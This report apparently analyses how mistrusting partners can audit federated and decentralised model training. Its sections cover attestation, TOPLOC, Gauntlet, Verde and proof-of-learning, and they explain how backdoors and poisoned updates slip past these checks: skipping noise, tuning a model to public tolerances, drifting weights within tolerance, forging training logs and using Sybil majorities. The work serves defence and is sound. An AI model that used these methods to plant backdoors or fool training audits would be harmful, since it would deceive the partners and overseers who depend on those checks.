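The same guarantee makes it hard for a single attacker to plant a backdoor if it limits how much one participant's whole contribution can change the model. This protection weakens as more attackers work together. Much weaker noise can still help, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested it with a loose cap. But a guarantee that hides only single records does not restrict an attacker who controls thousands of them, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that stronger settings can reduce accuracy too much.

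Noise can also help an attacker get past a filter. Suppose two honest updates to a model with a million weights typically differ by 0.001 in each weight, so they are a distance of 1 apart. If each participant adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the typical distance rises to about 1.7. An attacker who skips the noise can then move about 70% further from the honest updates without standing out. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* found that many of the guarantees for robust filters no longer hold once honest participants add noise, though careful tuning recovered reasonable accuracy.

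The partners could avoid this by letting the coordinator filter the original updates and add noise only to the result. They would then be back to showing the coordinator every update and trusting it to add the noise.

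## Proving what code ran with secure hardware

Secure hardware can give the partners evidence of which program the coordinator ran, so they have to take less on trust. The coordinator runs the agreed program in a protected part of the processor, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program. The partners can use similar hardware to show the coordinator how they trained.

### How attestation works

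A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its data from everything else on a machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the data stay encrypted in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor decrypts the data while the protected program works on them, and encrypts the results before they leave the processor.

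A partner in another country cannot see whether the coordinator is really using such an environment. Attestation lets the partner check. Suppose five allies have agreed on a program that filters their updates, averages them and adds noise:

1. The allies compute the program's hash, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program gives a completely different hash.
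2. Before sending an update, ally A sends the coordinator a random number, so that the coordinator cannot reuse an old report.
3. The coordinator's processor loads the program and computes the hash itself. It puts the hash, A's random number and its own firmware version in a report, and signs the report with a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. A checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker, then compares the hash with the one the allies agreed on.
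5. If they match, A encrypts its update so that only the program in the report can read it.

The hash has to cover the operating system as well as the program, because an altered operating system could be used to spy on a genuine program. The farm-data system in *Private Computation Space* (2026) therefore also hashes the core of the operating system and the startup settings.

### Whom the partners still have to trust

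A's only reason to believe the signature is the chip maker's certificate. Anyone who copied the secret keys, at the maker or at a factory in its supply chain, could sign a report for a machine with no protection. The partners also rely on the maker's firmware and chip design. According to ANSSI, none of the main platforms has been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products.

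The partners must also trust whoever reviewed the code, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it is sound. If two servers had attested to running ShieldFL, the two-server scheme that leaked updates, their reports would have confirmed that both were correctly running a flawed protocol. Someone must also check that the source code the reviewers read produces the program with the agreed hash, and repeat the work after every software update.

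Renting the machine means also trusting the cloud provider. ANSSI says that providers often supply startup firmware that customers cannot inspect, and that no current cloud service lets a customer verify every step in starting a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Partners with their own servers can make these checks, but they need expert engineers to do it.

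### Tracing a model back to its training

A single attestation at the start of training would not reveal, for example, a participant that ran the agreed program throughout but changed its dataset between rounds. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) therefore attests every step separately. In its main example, a participant trains the model and adds noise to its update, and the coordinator averages the updates and produces the new shared model. Each of these four tasks runs in its own protected environment and ends with a signed report containing hashes of its code, inputs and outputs.

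The participant's dataset needs a hash too. ExclaveFL divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, then combines the hashes and hashes them again until only one remains. Changing any record changes this final hash. The participant mixes a random number into the final hash before publishing it. Otherwise, an outsider who suspected that the participant held a particular dataset could hash that dataset and compare. The published value, called a commitment, ties the participant to the data without revealing anything useful about them.

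Each participant signs its reports and enters them in a transparency ledger, a shared record that allows additions but no changes or deletions. An auditor can then work backwards from the finished model. Suppose its hash is M8. The auditor finds the report with M8 as its output, sees which average went into it, and looks up the report that produced that average. That report lists five updates. Each update leads back through a noise step to one participant's training step, with its dataset commitment and the hash of the previous model, M7. The auditor repeats the process from M7 until reaching the model everyone started from.

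| What somebody does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A participant changes its dataset between rounds | A commitment that differs from the expected one |
| A participant multiplies its update after training | An update that no attested step produced |
| A participant alters the training program | A code hash that is not on the agreed list |
| A participant skips the noise | A missing step |
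| A participant resubmits an old update | A link that jumps between rounds |
| The coordinator leaves a partner out | Too few inputs to the average |
| A participant starts with false data | Nothing unusual |

Model replacement depends on a multiplied update, so it leaves a trace even when most participants are malicious. But the auditor builds this record after training ends, so the partners have to finish the audit before they deploy the model.

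A public ledger would also show outsiders which agencies trained together and how often. A classified project could instead keep the ledger within the group and give each partner a copy, so that nobody could change it without the others noticing.

### What ExclaveFL costs, and the hardware it lacks

Guo and colleagues tested a prototype with four participants and six models, the largest with 137 million parameters. ExclaveFL slowed five of the models by 5% to 9% compared with training without protection. It slowed the sixth, a small image classifier called LeNet, by 29%, because LeNet trains so quickly that short delays make up a large part of its training time.

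Creating and signing a report took 22 milliseconds, and hashing took 0.675 seconds per gigabyte. At that speed, hashing a 140 GB model, about the size of the American weapons laboratories' largest, would take a minute and a half, a small part of a round that lasts hours. Moving such a model between separate protected environments would probably take longer. ExclaveFL also works with NVFlare, the software those laboratories use, without changes to NVFlare's code.

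The main difficulty is that the design's hardware does not exist yet. An "exclave" would guarantee that code ran unaltered but would keep nothing secret. Guo and colleagues argue that this is safer, because most known flaws in secure hardware leak secrets, and an attacker who obtains the right keys can impersonate a protected environment. An exclave would have no such keys in its memory. However, the prototype ran on existing AMD processors in Microsoft's cloud, where protected virtual machines hold such keys. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft, which rents out the hardware.

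ANSSI is less reassuring about whether protected code runs unaltered. It says that in recent years researchers have demonstrated many attacks that interfere with what a protected virtual machine does.

Giving up secrecy also lets the coordinator read the updates it receives, so ExclaveFL relies on participants to protect their updates by adding noise. Noise reduces accuracy too much for a small group, which would still need an ordinary trusted execution environment to hide its updates from the coordinator's staff.

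### Recording how a drone trained

Small devices may not be able to run all their training in a protected environment. Zhang, Jin and colleagues' system, Sentinel, runs only a recorder there (*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, 2025). They designed it for military devices that an enemy might hack, and the US Office of Naval Research funded part of the work.

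Sentinel adds instructions to the training program that send information to the recorder as the program runs. The recorder logs the program's path and any change to important values. The data and settings must stay as they were when training began, and each change to the weights must follow from the preceding calculation. At the end of the round, the recorder signs the log together with the update. The coordinator compares the log with the path an honest program would take, and discards the update if they differ. Sentinel can therefore keep a bad update out of the model, whereas ExclaveFL finds it afterwards.

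In tests with 100 simulated participants, attackers either diverted the program to a malicious training routine or replaced its finished update. None of their backdoors worked against Sentinel in any of eight tests. Against FLTrust, the best of the filters that Zhang and colleagues compared, the success rate ranged from 0.1% to 49.5%. Both attacks suited Sentinel because they interfere with the program, which the recorder monitors. The tests did not include attackers who gave false data to an unaltered program.

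Zhang and colleagues also say that Sentinel gave the highest accuracy against attackers who only wanted to ruin the model, but their results are more mixed. In one test on evenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, the coordinate-wise median reached 68.5% accuracy and Sentinel reached 67.2%.

On Raspberry Pi computers, which cost about as much as a cheap phone, recording made training 9% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The coordinator checked each log in under 7 milliseconds.

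Sentinel assumes a trustworthy coordinator and gives participants no evidence about it. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the recorder, but Zhang and colleagues say that a full defence against physical attacks needs more research. This gap is serious for equipment that an enemy could capture. The recorder runs in TrustZone, a protected area in Arm processors. TrustZone does not itself provide this kind of remote attestation, so ANSSI leaves it out of its analysis and Sentinel has to add its own attestation.

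### Google's keyboard

Google has used attestation to let outsiders check a coordinator. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, and Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses it to find new words that people type. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now trains some of Gboard's language models this way too.

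In this system, phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. This is no longer federated learning by the usual definition, because the data leave the device. Google adopted a broader definition in 2024, based on participants' control over who may process their data and how.

Before uploading, a phone gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment. The phone checks that a public log lists both the service's software and a policy containing the complete training program. It then encrypts its examples under that policy. The key service gives the decryption key only to machines that attest to running the listed program. That program trains the model, adds noise for differential privacy and releases the result to Google's staff. Anyone can read the program in the log.

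The key service also controls restarts after a crash. Suppose the program computes a total of 100, adds random noise and releases 103. If an operator could rerun that step many times and get 96, 105, 99 and so on, the average would reveal the true total. The service therefore records the latest release and does not let the program resume from an earlier point.

The new system trained a Japanese model on 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days. The older system reached only 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the model may reveal about any one user. In a trial with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as well with the new model as with the previous one.

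Daly and colleagues have so far used the system to train models with up to 10 million parameters. The weapons laboratories' largest model is 7,000 times bigger. They say that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment. Google also uses the approach to study how people use its generative AI features. A language model reads their conversations in the protected environment and releases only combined, noisy statistics, as Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains. This requires running a large model, which is easier than training one.

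Outsiders can check how Google protects the data, but they learn less about the model's quality. Google can load some secret settings and processing code. An auditor can confirm from the public program that these cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, but cannot confirm that they improve the keyboard.

The isolation is also incomplete. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), all at Google, warn that a compromised operator could still get around the privacy guarantee. They list six kinds of leak and describe defences against two.

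Agencies could copy the public program and the key service and still send updates instead of data. Uploading encrypted archives, as the phones upload their encrypted examples, would be a much bigger step. A law that forbids copying classified records may well forbid encrypted copies, and one hardware failure could expose every agency's archives at once.

### Genuine data, honest training and a safe model

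Attestation provides good evidence that training followed the agreement, but much weaker evidence that the data were genuine or the model is safe. For example, a border agency whose archive contains mislabelled vehicles could commit to that archive and produce a perfect set of reports. Guo and colleagues say an auditor can detect a poisoned dataset by comparing its commitment with the expected one. But the expected commitment comes from the agency, so the comparison detects only changes made after that commitment.

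The commitment could still help an investigation. If the allies learn a year later that a supplier sold false images, a cleared investigator could check whether the agency's archive contained them. The agency could not substitute a cleaner archive, because the new archive's hash would not match the commitment. This works only if the agency has kept the original data and lets the investigator examine it.

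Attested code could also count a participant's examples instead of accepting the number it reports, though a dishonest participant could still inflate the count by filling its archive with copies.

The partners could run their safety tests on the finished model in a protected environment and attest the results. This would show that the scores belong to the exact version they are about to deploy, though the tests could still miss a backdoor.

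### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers use secure hardware to protect themselves from whoever runs the data centre. ANSSI thinks this hardware is not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises customers worried about such an attack to find a provider they trust or to keep their own machines under physical control. In federated learning, participants need protection from a hostile partner that already has physical control of its own machine.

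Researchers broke attestation through physical access to the machine, in work published in 2025 and summarised in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. AMD (2025) responded in a security bulletin that it planned no fix because its technology does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also states that such attacks are out of scope.

This undermines one of ExclaveFL's central assumptions. Guo and colleagues define an exclave as secure even against administrators with physical access, but the AMD technology in their prototype does not offer that protection. A participant that could forge attestations could fill the ledger with false reports, and there would be no missing links to alert an auditor.

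Attestation is more useful to a group that mainly fears intruders breaking into an honest member's systems than to one that suspects a member government. An intruder working from abroad usually has no physical access to the server, so they have to defeat the hardware's protections through software. Researchers have done this too, but manufacturers treat such flaws as their responsibility and often release fixes.

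Partners who suspect each other could control access to the machines jointly, with guards from several countries or seals that each partner inspects. Joint control would be easier for the coordinator's machine, which holds only updates and models. At a participant's site, it would bring foreign inspectors close to the classified data that the participant wants to keep to itself.

### Relying on foreign chips

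AMD and Intel, which make the server processors in these systems, and NVIDIA, which made the graphics processors in ExclaveFL's tests, are all American. The American weapons laboratories would therefore depend mostly on domestic companies, but for France or Japan, every attestation would rely on a foreign company's certificate. ANSSI warns that the hardware offers no protection against a dishonest manufacturer or anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. In an alliance that includes the United States, the other members would check their American partner's work by relying on companies that the American government might be able to coerce.

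Partners rely on the hardware maker to keep supplying firmware fixes for new flaws, as well as to be honest. If a trade dispute cut off those fixes, the machines would keep signing reports, but partners would have less and less reason to believe them. In a joint statement in November 2025, ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, said Europe's dependence on non-European technology creates risks to confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure.

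One partial remedy would be to run the averaging on processors from two makers and accept the result only if the two results match. This would add little computing time, because averaging took less than 1% of the time in ExclaveFL's test of its largest model. An attacker would then have to compromise both makers' hardware to change the result. The remedy would not help against a government with power over both makers, and it would not keep the updates secret, since either machine could leak them. A state could also commission its own processors, but its partners would then have to trust that state's certificates instead.

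## Checking the work of strangers in open training runs

Attestation depends on suitable hardware and a chip maker that the partners trust. INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B, two training runs that let outsiders contribute computing power over the internet, relied instead on checking the work itself. They are a harder test of auditing than any institutional project because the contributors signed no partnership agreement, most had no history with the organisers, and payment for useful work gives people a reason to fake it.

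Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest open training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4, but that their scale was growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI calls trust an important problem but doesn't expect it to stop that growth. A state would need stricter checks, because they would have to stop well-funded saboteurs as well as cheats who want to be paid without doing the work.

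### INTELLECT-2: outsiders write the answers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the start-up Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could install the company's software, which checked their machine's processors, memory and internet connection and then registered the machine. A central coordinator sent each new machine an invitation. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

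The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. Outsiders downloaded the current model and used it to answer maths and coding problems from a public set of 285,000. Prime Intellect computed every update on its own cluster, so outsiders could not send manipulated updates, but they could still send false answers, a form of data poisoning.

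Prime Intellect's validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. The main check, TOPLOC, tests whether the right model produced an answer. Others covered particular ways of cheating:

- A worker might cut answers short to save computing time. Each answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- A worker might pick easy problems. The software chose them using a number calculated from the worker's address, the training step and its count of submissions, and validators could repeat the calculation.
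- A worker might let a small, cheap model write the answers and run the large one only to produce the TOPLOC record. Validators looked for words that the large model would have been unlikely to choose.

If a file failed, the system rejected it, expelled the worker and "slashed" it, a blockchain term for confiscating a deposit.

Scoring was less secure. Workers' machines ran the code that the model wrote, and workers reported the scores. Jaghouar and colleagues list only one check on these scores, which is that they fall within set bounds. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a worker who swapped the two scores would stay within bounds. A worker could also generate many answers to each problem and submit only the ones they liked. TOPLOC would accept them all, because the right model wrote them.

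Passing the checks is also weak evidence of the finished model's quality. Jaghouar and colleagues say that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse, though they say it is unclear whether decentralised training was the cause.

### How TOPLOC recognises a model

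For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Another model given the same text would produce different numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers as a fingerprint. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state and packs them, with their positions, into a 258-byte record. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing the complete lists for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

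The validator feeds the finished answer into the correct model and compares the numbers. It can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to write them one at a time. Jaghouar and colleagues say this makes checking up to 100 times faster than producing the answer.

Ong and colleagues, most of whom work for Prime Intellect, report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests and never flagged honest work. A supplier might make such changes to save money or slip in a hidden instruction. Very slight changes to the weights would be harder to detect, because TOPLOC has to tolerate small differences.

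### Why two chips give different numbers

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

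Graphics processors divide long sums into parts and combine the results in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of chips working together. The order can slightly change the total, and any difference carries into later calculations. In training, the difference also enters the weights, so the next step starts from a slightly different model.

A validator who required identical numbers would therefore reject honest work. For the 16-bit numbers common in language models, TOPLOC allows up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in their exponent, which gives a number's size to within a factor of two. The rest may differ by an average of up to 10 steps, on a scale with 128 steps between one power of two and the next. For a number just above 1, 10 steps is about 8%. Honest workers stayed within these limits on all the chips Ong and colleagues tried. But the limits are public,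 so an attacker could adjust a model privately until its answers passed.

Tolerating small mismatches is more dangerous when the check covers training, because small changes can add up. Suppose an auditor lets a weight differ by 0.001 after each step, and starts each check from the value the participant reported for the previous step. An honest participant's rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. An attacker who always shifts the weight in the same direction could move it by 1.0 over 1,000 steps and pass every check.

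### Covenant-72B: outsiders compute the updates

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that was also trained by strangers, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly public web text. Anyone could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

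In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for 20 minutes on text the system assigned them, then compressed their updates and uploaded them to cloud storage. A validator, a participant that judges the others' work, chose up to 20 updates to average.

The scoring method, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe. The validator tries out a small part of an update and measures whether the model improves:

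score = L(w, D) − L(w + βΔ, D)

Here w is the current model, Δ the update, L the model's error on a sample of text D, and β a small number that sets how much of the update to try. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the error gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks the participants it has tested and keeps a running rating of each, as online games do for players.

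A participant could score well without training by copying someone else's update from the cloud. The validator therefore also compares how much the update reduces the error on the participant's assigned text with how much it does so on other text. If A trained on its assigned text, its update might reduce the error by 0.005 on that text and by 0.003 on other text. An update copied from B would reduce the error about equally on both, so A's standing would drift towards zero.

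Quicker checks test whether an update arrives on time, has the right format and comes from a participant whose model matches the validator's. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplied a participant's standing by 0.75, so five in a row left it with less than a quarter of its previous standing.

In the Covenant-72B training run, the validator left failed updates out of the average, and another participant could take the place of the one who had submitted the failed update. An average of 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of these updates. It left out the rest for reasons that included failed checks and low quality, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many participants they suspected of cheating. The system also scaled the chosen updates according to their median length so that one very large update could not dominate the average.

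### What a good score misses

Like Bant, the filter that tests updates on trusted data, Gauntlet can miss a backdoor if its test text does not contain the trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that one bad update may do damage before its sender's rating falls. They say that giving all chosen updates the same length greatly reduced the second risk. Their published simulations compared an ordinary participant with one that used more data and one that had fallen behind, none of which was trying to plant a backdoor.

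Participants also had to trust the validators. In the 2025 run, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of chosen participants. An attacker who controlled that validator could have excluded honest work.

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the model, later left Bittensor and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control over the network than its public image suggested. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation. Steeves and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had both co-written the 2025 paper. Allies might similarly fall out over a coordinator, even if every check on the participants worked.

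### Repeating the work

An auditor can also check a participant's work by repeating the training with the same starting weights, data and program, then comparing the results. Repeating everything would double the computing bill, so auditors usually have to pick a sample.

Sampling works much better against laziness than against sabotage. Suppose a participant reports 1,000 training steps and the auditor repeats 50 at random. If the participant faked half the steps to save money, the auditor is almost certain to catch it. The chance of detection falls to about 40% if the participant tampered with ten steps, and to 5% if it tampered with one, yet a single bad update can be enough to plant a backdoor. Fines and expulsion make cheating unprofitable for someone who wants tokens, but a foreign intelligence service may be willing to accept these penalties.

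*Verde*, a method from the start-up Gensyn, has several trainers do the same job instead of relying on a sample. A referee steps in only if their results differ. Suppose two trainers disagree after 1,024 steps. The referee compares their records at step 512. If the records match, the dispute began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Halving the range ten times identifies the first step on which they disagree. The referee can then narrow the dispute to one operation within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and carry out that operation itself.

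This only works if honest trainers get identical results, since rounding differences would otherwise look like cheating. *Verde* (2025) therefore comes with RepOps, a software library that makes calculations give the same result every time. Checkers then don't have to accept small differences, which an attacker could use to hide tampering.

However, at least one of the trainers must be honest. *Verde* warns that trainers should be unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented machines in the same data centre. It also leaves open how to pay them for duplicated work.

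### Training logs and how to forge them

In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in each interval. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the logged weights.

Rounding differences again force the verifier to allow some tolerance, which a forger can exploit. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the forger wants a log that ends at 8, the weight's value in a model it stole. If the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1, the forger can invent 100 intervals in which the weight rises by 0.08 and claim to have trained with tiny steps. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weight barely moves, so it ends about 0.08 from the saved value, which is within the tolerance.

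Verifiers could reject such small steps, but other forgeries look more natural. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed that an attacker can slightly alter training examples until they appear to produce the weights the attacker wants, using much less computing than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), co-written by several of the method's inventors, found forgeries that needed less computing and worked against a wider range of verifiers. It concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

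Partners could make forgery harder by requiring each participant to publish a hash of every saved copy of the model as training proceeds. A forger could then no longer start from a finished model and invent its training history, but could still cheat during training, within whatever tolerance the verifier allowed.

### Proving a training run without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a participant prove that it ran the agreed program without revealing its data. The participant first commits to a dataset and a starting model, then proves that running the program on that dataset produces the new model. The proof covers the whole calculation, whereas the proofs used with secure aggregation mostly show that a hidden update stays within a limit. Rounding causes no dispute, because the proof fixes exactly how to round. Like attestation, the proof would not detect false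 data.

*Kaizen* (2024), a design by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, generates proofs that are quick to check but slow to produce. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, a proof is under 2 MB and takes a fraction of a second to check, however many training steps it covers. Producing it takes about 15 minutes for each step on a batch of 16 images.

Covenant-72B has 7,200 times as many weights. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one step would take 75 days to prove, and the 30 steps that a participant completed in a 20-minute round would take more than six years. These estimates are optimistic because each step used 192 passages of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 16 images. Training only a small adapter would not solve the problem, because the proof would still have to cover the calculations in the rest of the model.

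Proving that a model produced a particular answer is easier than proving how it was trained, but still slow. Ong and colleagues' figures for zkLLM, a system for such proofs, suggest about 15 minutes for one calculation with a 13-billion-parameter model. For now, agencies could use proofs of training for small classifiers, and perhaps for a few randomly chosen training steps, but not for a large language model.

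### One party with many names

Several of these checks assume that participants are independent. On an open network, one party can register many times, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the organisers using *Verde*'s system give each job to three trainers at random. If one attacker controls 30% of the registered names, it will hold all three places for about 3% of jobs, leaving no honest trainer to object. If it controls 60%, that share rises to about 22%.

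Gauntlet discourages false names in two ways. Each name gets different text to train on, so submitting one update under several names earns little. Payment also depends on the square of a participant's score. A participant with a score of 2 receives four shares, while two participants with scores of 1 each receive two shares in total. Someone with ten processors should therefore earn more by combining them under one name.

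Neither measure stops an attacker who is willing to do the work and lose money. Covenant-72B averaged at most 20 updates at a time, so an attacker with eleven identities would have had a majority if all eleven scored well enough to be included. At eight processors each, they would have needed 88 processors, which any serious intelligence service could afford. A majority could also control the median update length, which the system used to scale the updates.

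The blockchain does not show how many independent parties took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 registered identities and call this a lower bound on participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner may also have held several identities, so the true number could be lower.

A newer run relied more on controlling who could join. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), 330 machines helped to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. A central service checked that each machine was running an unmodified copy of the software, then gave it a signed credential that soon expired. The organisers could expel a participant by refusing to renew its credential, and could bar everything registered under the same identity.

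This makes it easier to hold a known participant to account, but it does not show what that participant does after admission. Avraham and colleagues say the organisers had no privileged way to confirm that admitted machines were doing their work, so they had to rely on those machines' own reports and on what other machines could detect.

Governments in an alliance know who their partners are, so fake participants are less of a risk. They still have to check who controls each partner. Three agencies that use the same contractor, or three small states whose systems are run by one larger state, may count as three votes in a median and three separate trainers in a dispute, even though one party can direct them all.

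### When the auditor cannot have the data

Kryś and colleagues hope that decentralised training will open up private data and help countries cooperate, because the data would not have to cross borders. But INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B were comparatively easy to check because their data were public. Most of the methods would require an agency to show an auditor what it joined a federated project to protect:

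| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The model, the question and the answer |
| Gauntlet's main score | The update and some relevant test data |
| Gauntlet's test for copying | The participant's assigned training data as well |
| Recomputation, including *Verde* | The exact data for every step it repeats |
| Proof-of-learning | The log and the data for the intervals it checks |
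| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A commitment to the data and the proof |

With unclassified test data, Gauntlet's main score could still catch a badly broken update, but like other filters that use trusted data, it could underrate a partner with rare knowledge. Gauntlet's test for copying would not work, because it depends on knowing what each participant trained on.

*Verde* would need two or more trainers with the same data. A government could use two of its own agencies, and comparing their results might reveal an honest mistake or an intruder in one of them. This would give its allies little protection against the government itself, which could tell both agencies to give the same false answer.

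A cleared inspector could also recompute part of the training inside the participating agency's building. The agency would commit to its data before training, and the inspector would later choose a few steps at random and repeat them on a separate machine. With software such as RepOps, the results should match exactly. The data would stay in the building, and the machine could too. The inspector would have to be able to trust that machine, and the agency would have to accept a foreign inspector on site, as it would under joint control of secure hardware.

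## Detecting financial crime across banks

Banks, like government agencies, cannot freely share their records with outsiders, but some fraud schemes run through several banks and countries, and no single bank sees enough to notice them. In 2022 and 2023, the British and American governments held parallel competitions to find ways for banks to train a shared detector without revealing their records. NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* gives the combined prize money as $1.6 million. PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. Teams could work on financial crime, pandemic forecasting or both.

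### Payments in one place, account records in another

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, created artificial payments for the financial crime track. The artificial account records came from BNY Mellon and Deutsche Bank, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) describes about 4 million rows of data, covering roughly a month of payments between 50 institutions.

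Only Swift's side held the sender, receiver, amount and time of each payment, and a label that marked it as normal or anomalous. The banks held names, addresses and a flag for each account, such as "account frozen", "account recently opened" or "beneficiary deceased". The task was to train a model that would help Swift spot anomalous payments without either side seeing the other's records.

Swift and the banks had to combine different facts about the same payment, because federated averaging does not suit a bank that has no payments or labels to train a detector on.

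### A design that computes both answers

A Rutgers University team called Scarlet Pets won the American financial crime track. Its system extracted features from the banks' records and added them, in protected form, to the payment data. The messaging network (Swift's role in the contest) then trained the model itself.

Visa Research won a smaller special prize with a design that is easier to follow. Its team noticed that the flag was the only thing the banks knew that the network didn't, and reduced it to "normal" or "abnormal". As NIST describes it, training then works like this:

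1. The network takes a batch of payments. For each one, it calculates how the model should change if the account is normal, and how it should change if the account is abnormal.
2. The network and the bank enter a multi-party computation, a cryptographic protocol that calculates a joint result without showing either party the other's input. The network puts in both changes and the bank puts in the flag.
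3. The protocol picks the correct change for each payment, and neither party learns which one it picked.
4. A third party, the aggregator, adds random noise.

A batch of three payments and a model with a single weight show why the noise matters.

| Payment | Change if normal | Change if abnormal | Bank's flag | Change picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | Normal | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Abnormal | 6 |
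| 3 | 4 | 5 | Normal | 4 |
| Total | | | | 13 |

The network calculated the possible changes itself, so it can try all eight combinations. Only one of them adds up to 13, so the exact total would reveal all three flags. If the aggregator adds noise of 2, the network sees 15, which wrongly suggests that accounts 1 and 3 are the abnormal ones. Larger batches allow more combinations, but a model with thousands of weights also gives the network thousands of totals to compare, so the aggregator still needs to add noise.

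To judge a new payment, Swift calculates one score for a normal account and another for an abnormal one, and a similar protocol picks between them using the bank's flag. The flag is harder to keep secret here. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, and Swift then reads 0.9, it knows that the bank has flagged the account. Encryption cannot prevent this, because Swift needs the score and the score is useful only if it depends on the flag. Two governments would have the same difficulty if one screened travellers using the other's secret watchlist, because the government doing the screening could identify people on the list from jumps in their scores.

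### What the judges measured

Judges scored entries out of 100, with up to 35 points for privacy, 20 for accuracy, and 20 for efficiency and scalability, which covered training time, memory and network traffic. The remaining 25 points were for innovation, ease of use and adaptability. The organisers excluded secure hardware so that every entry could run on identical machines.

For accuracy, the judges used the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous payments that the model flags. The percentage of correct answers would have been misleading, because if one payment in 1,000 is anomalous, a model that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. To calculate the area, the judges used the model's output to rank the payments from most to least suspicious, then averaged the precision at each anomalous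 one. For example, if two of five payments are anomalous and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the score is 0.83.

Neither NIST's page on the winners nor Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* gives any team's scores for accuracy, privacy or efficiency, although Qi says many teams planned to publish their own results. Scarlet Pets said its model was comparable in accuracy to one trained on pooled data.

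That claim is hard to judge without knowing how much privacy the team gave up to get the result. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the instructions for British competitors, suggested reporting accuracy at three levels of differential privacy, with ε at about 0 ("strong"), 1 ("moderate") and 5 ("weak"). A system that was accurate only at the weak level would give a bank's customers little formal protection, because with an ε of 5, an attacker who was 50% sure of a guess about a record could become 99% sure.

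### What the red teams found

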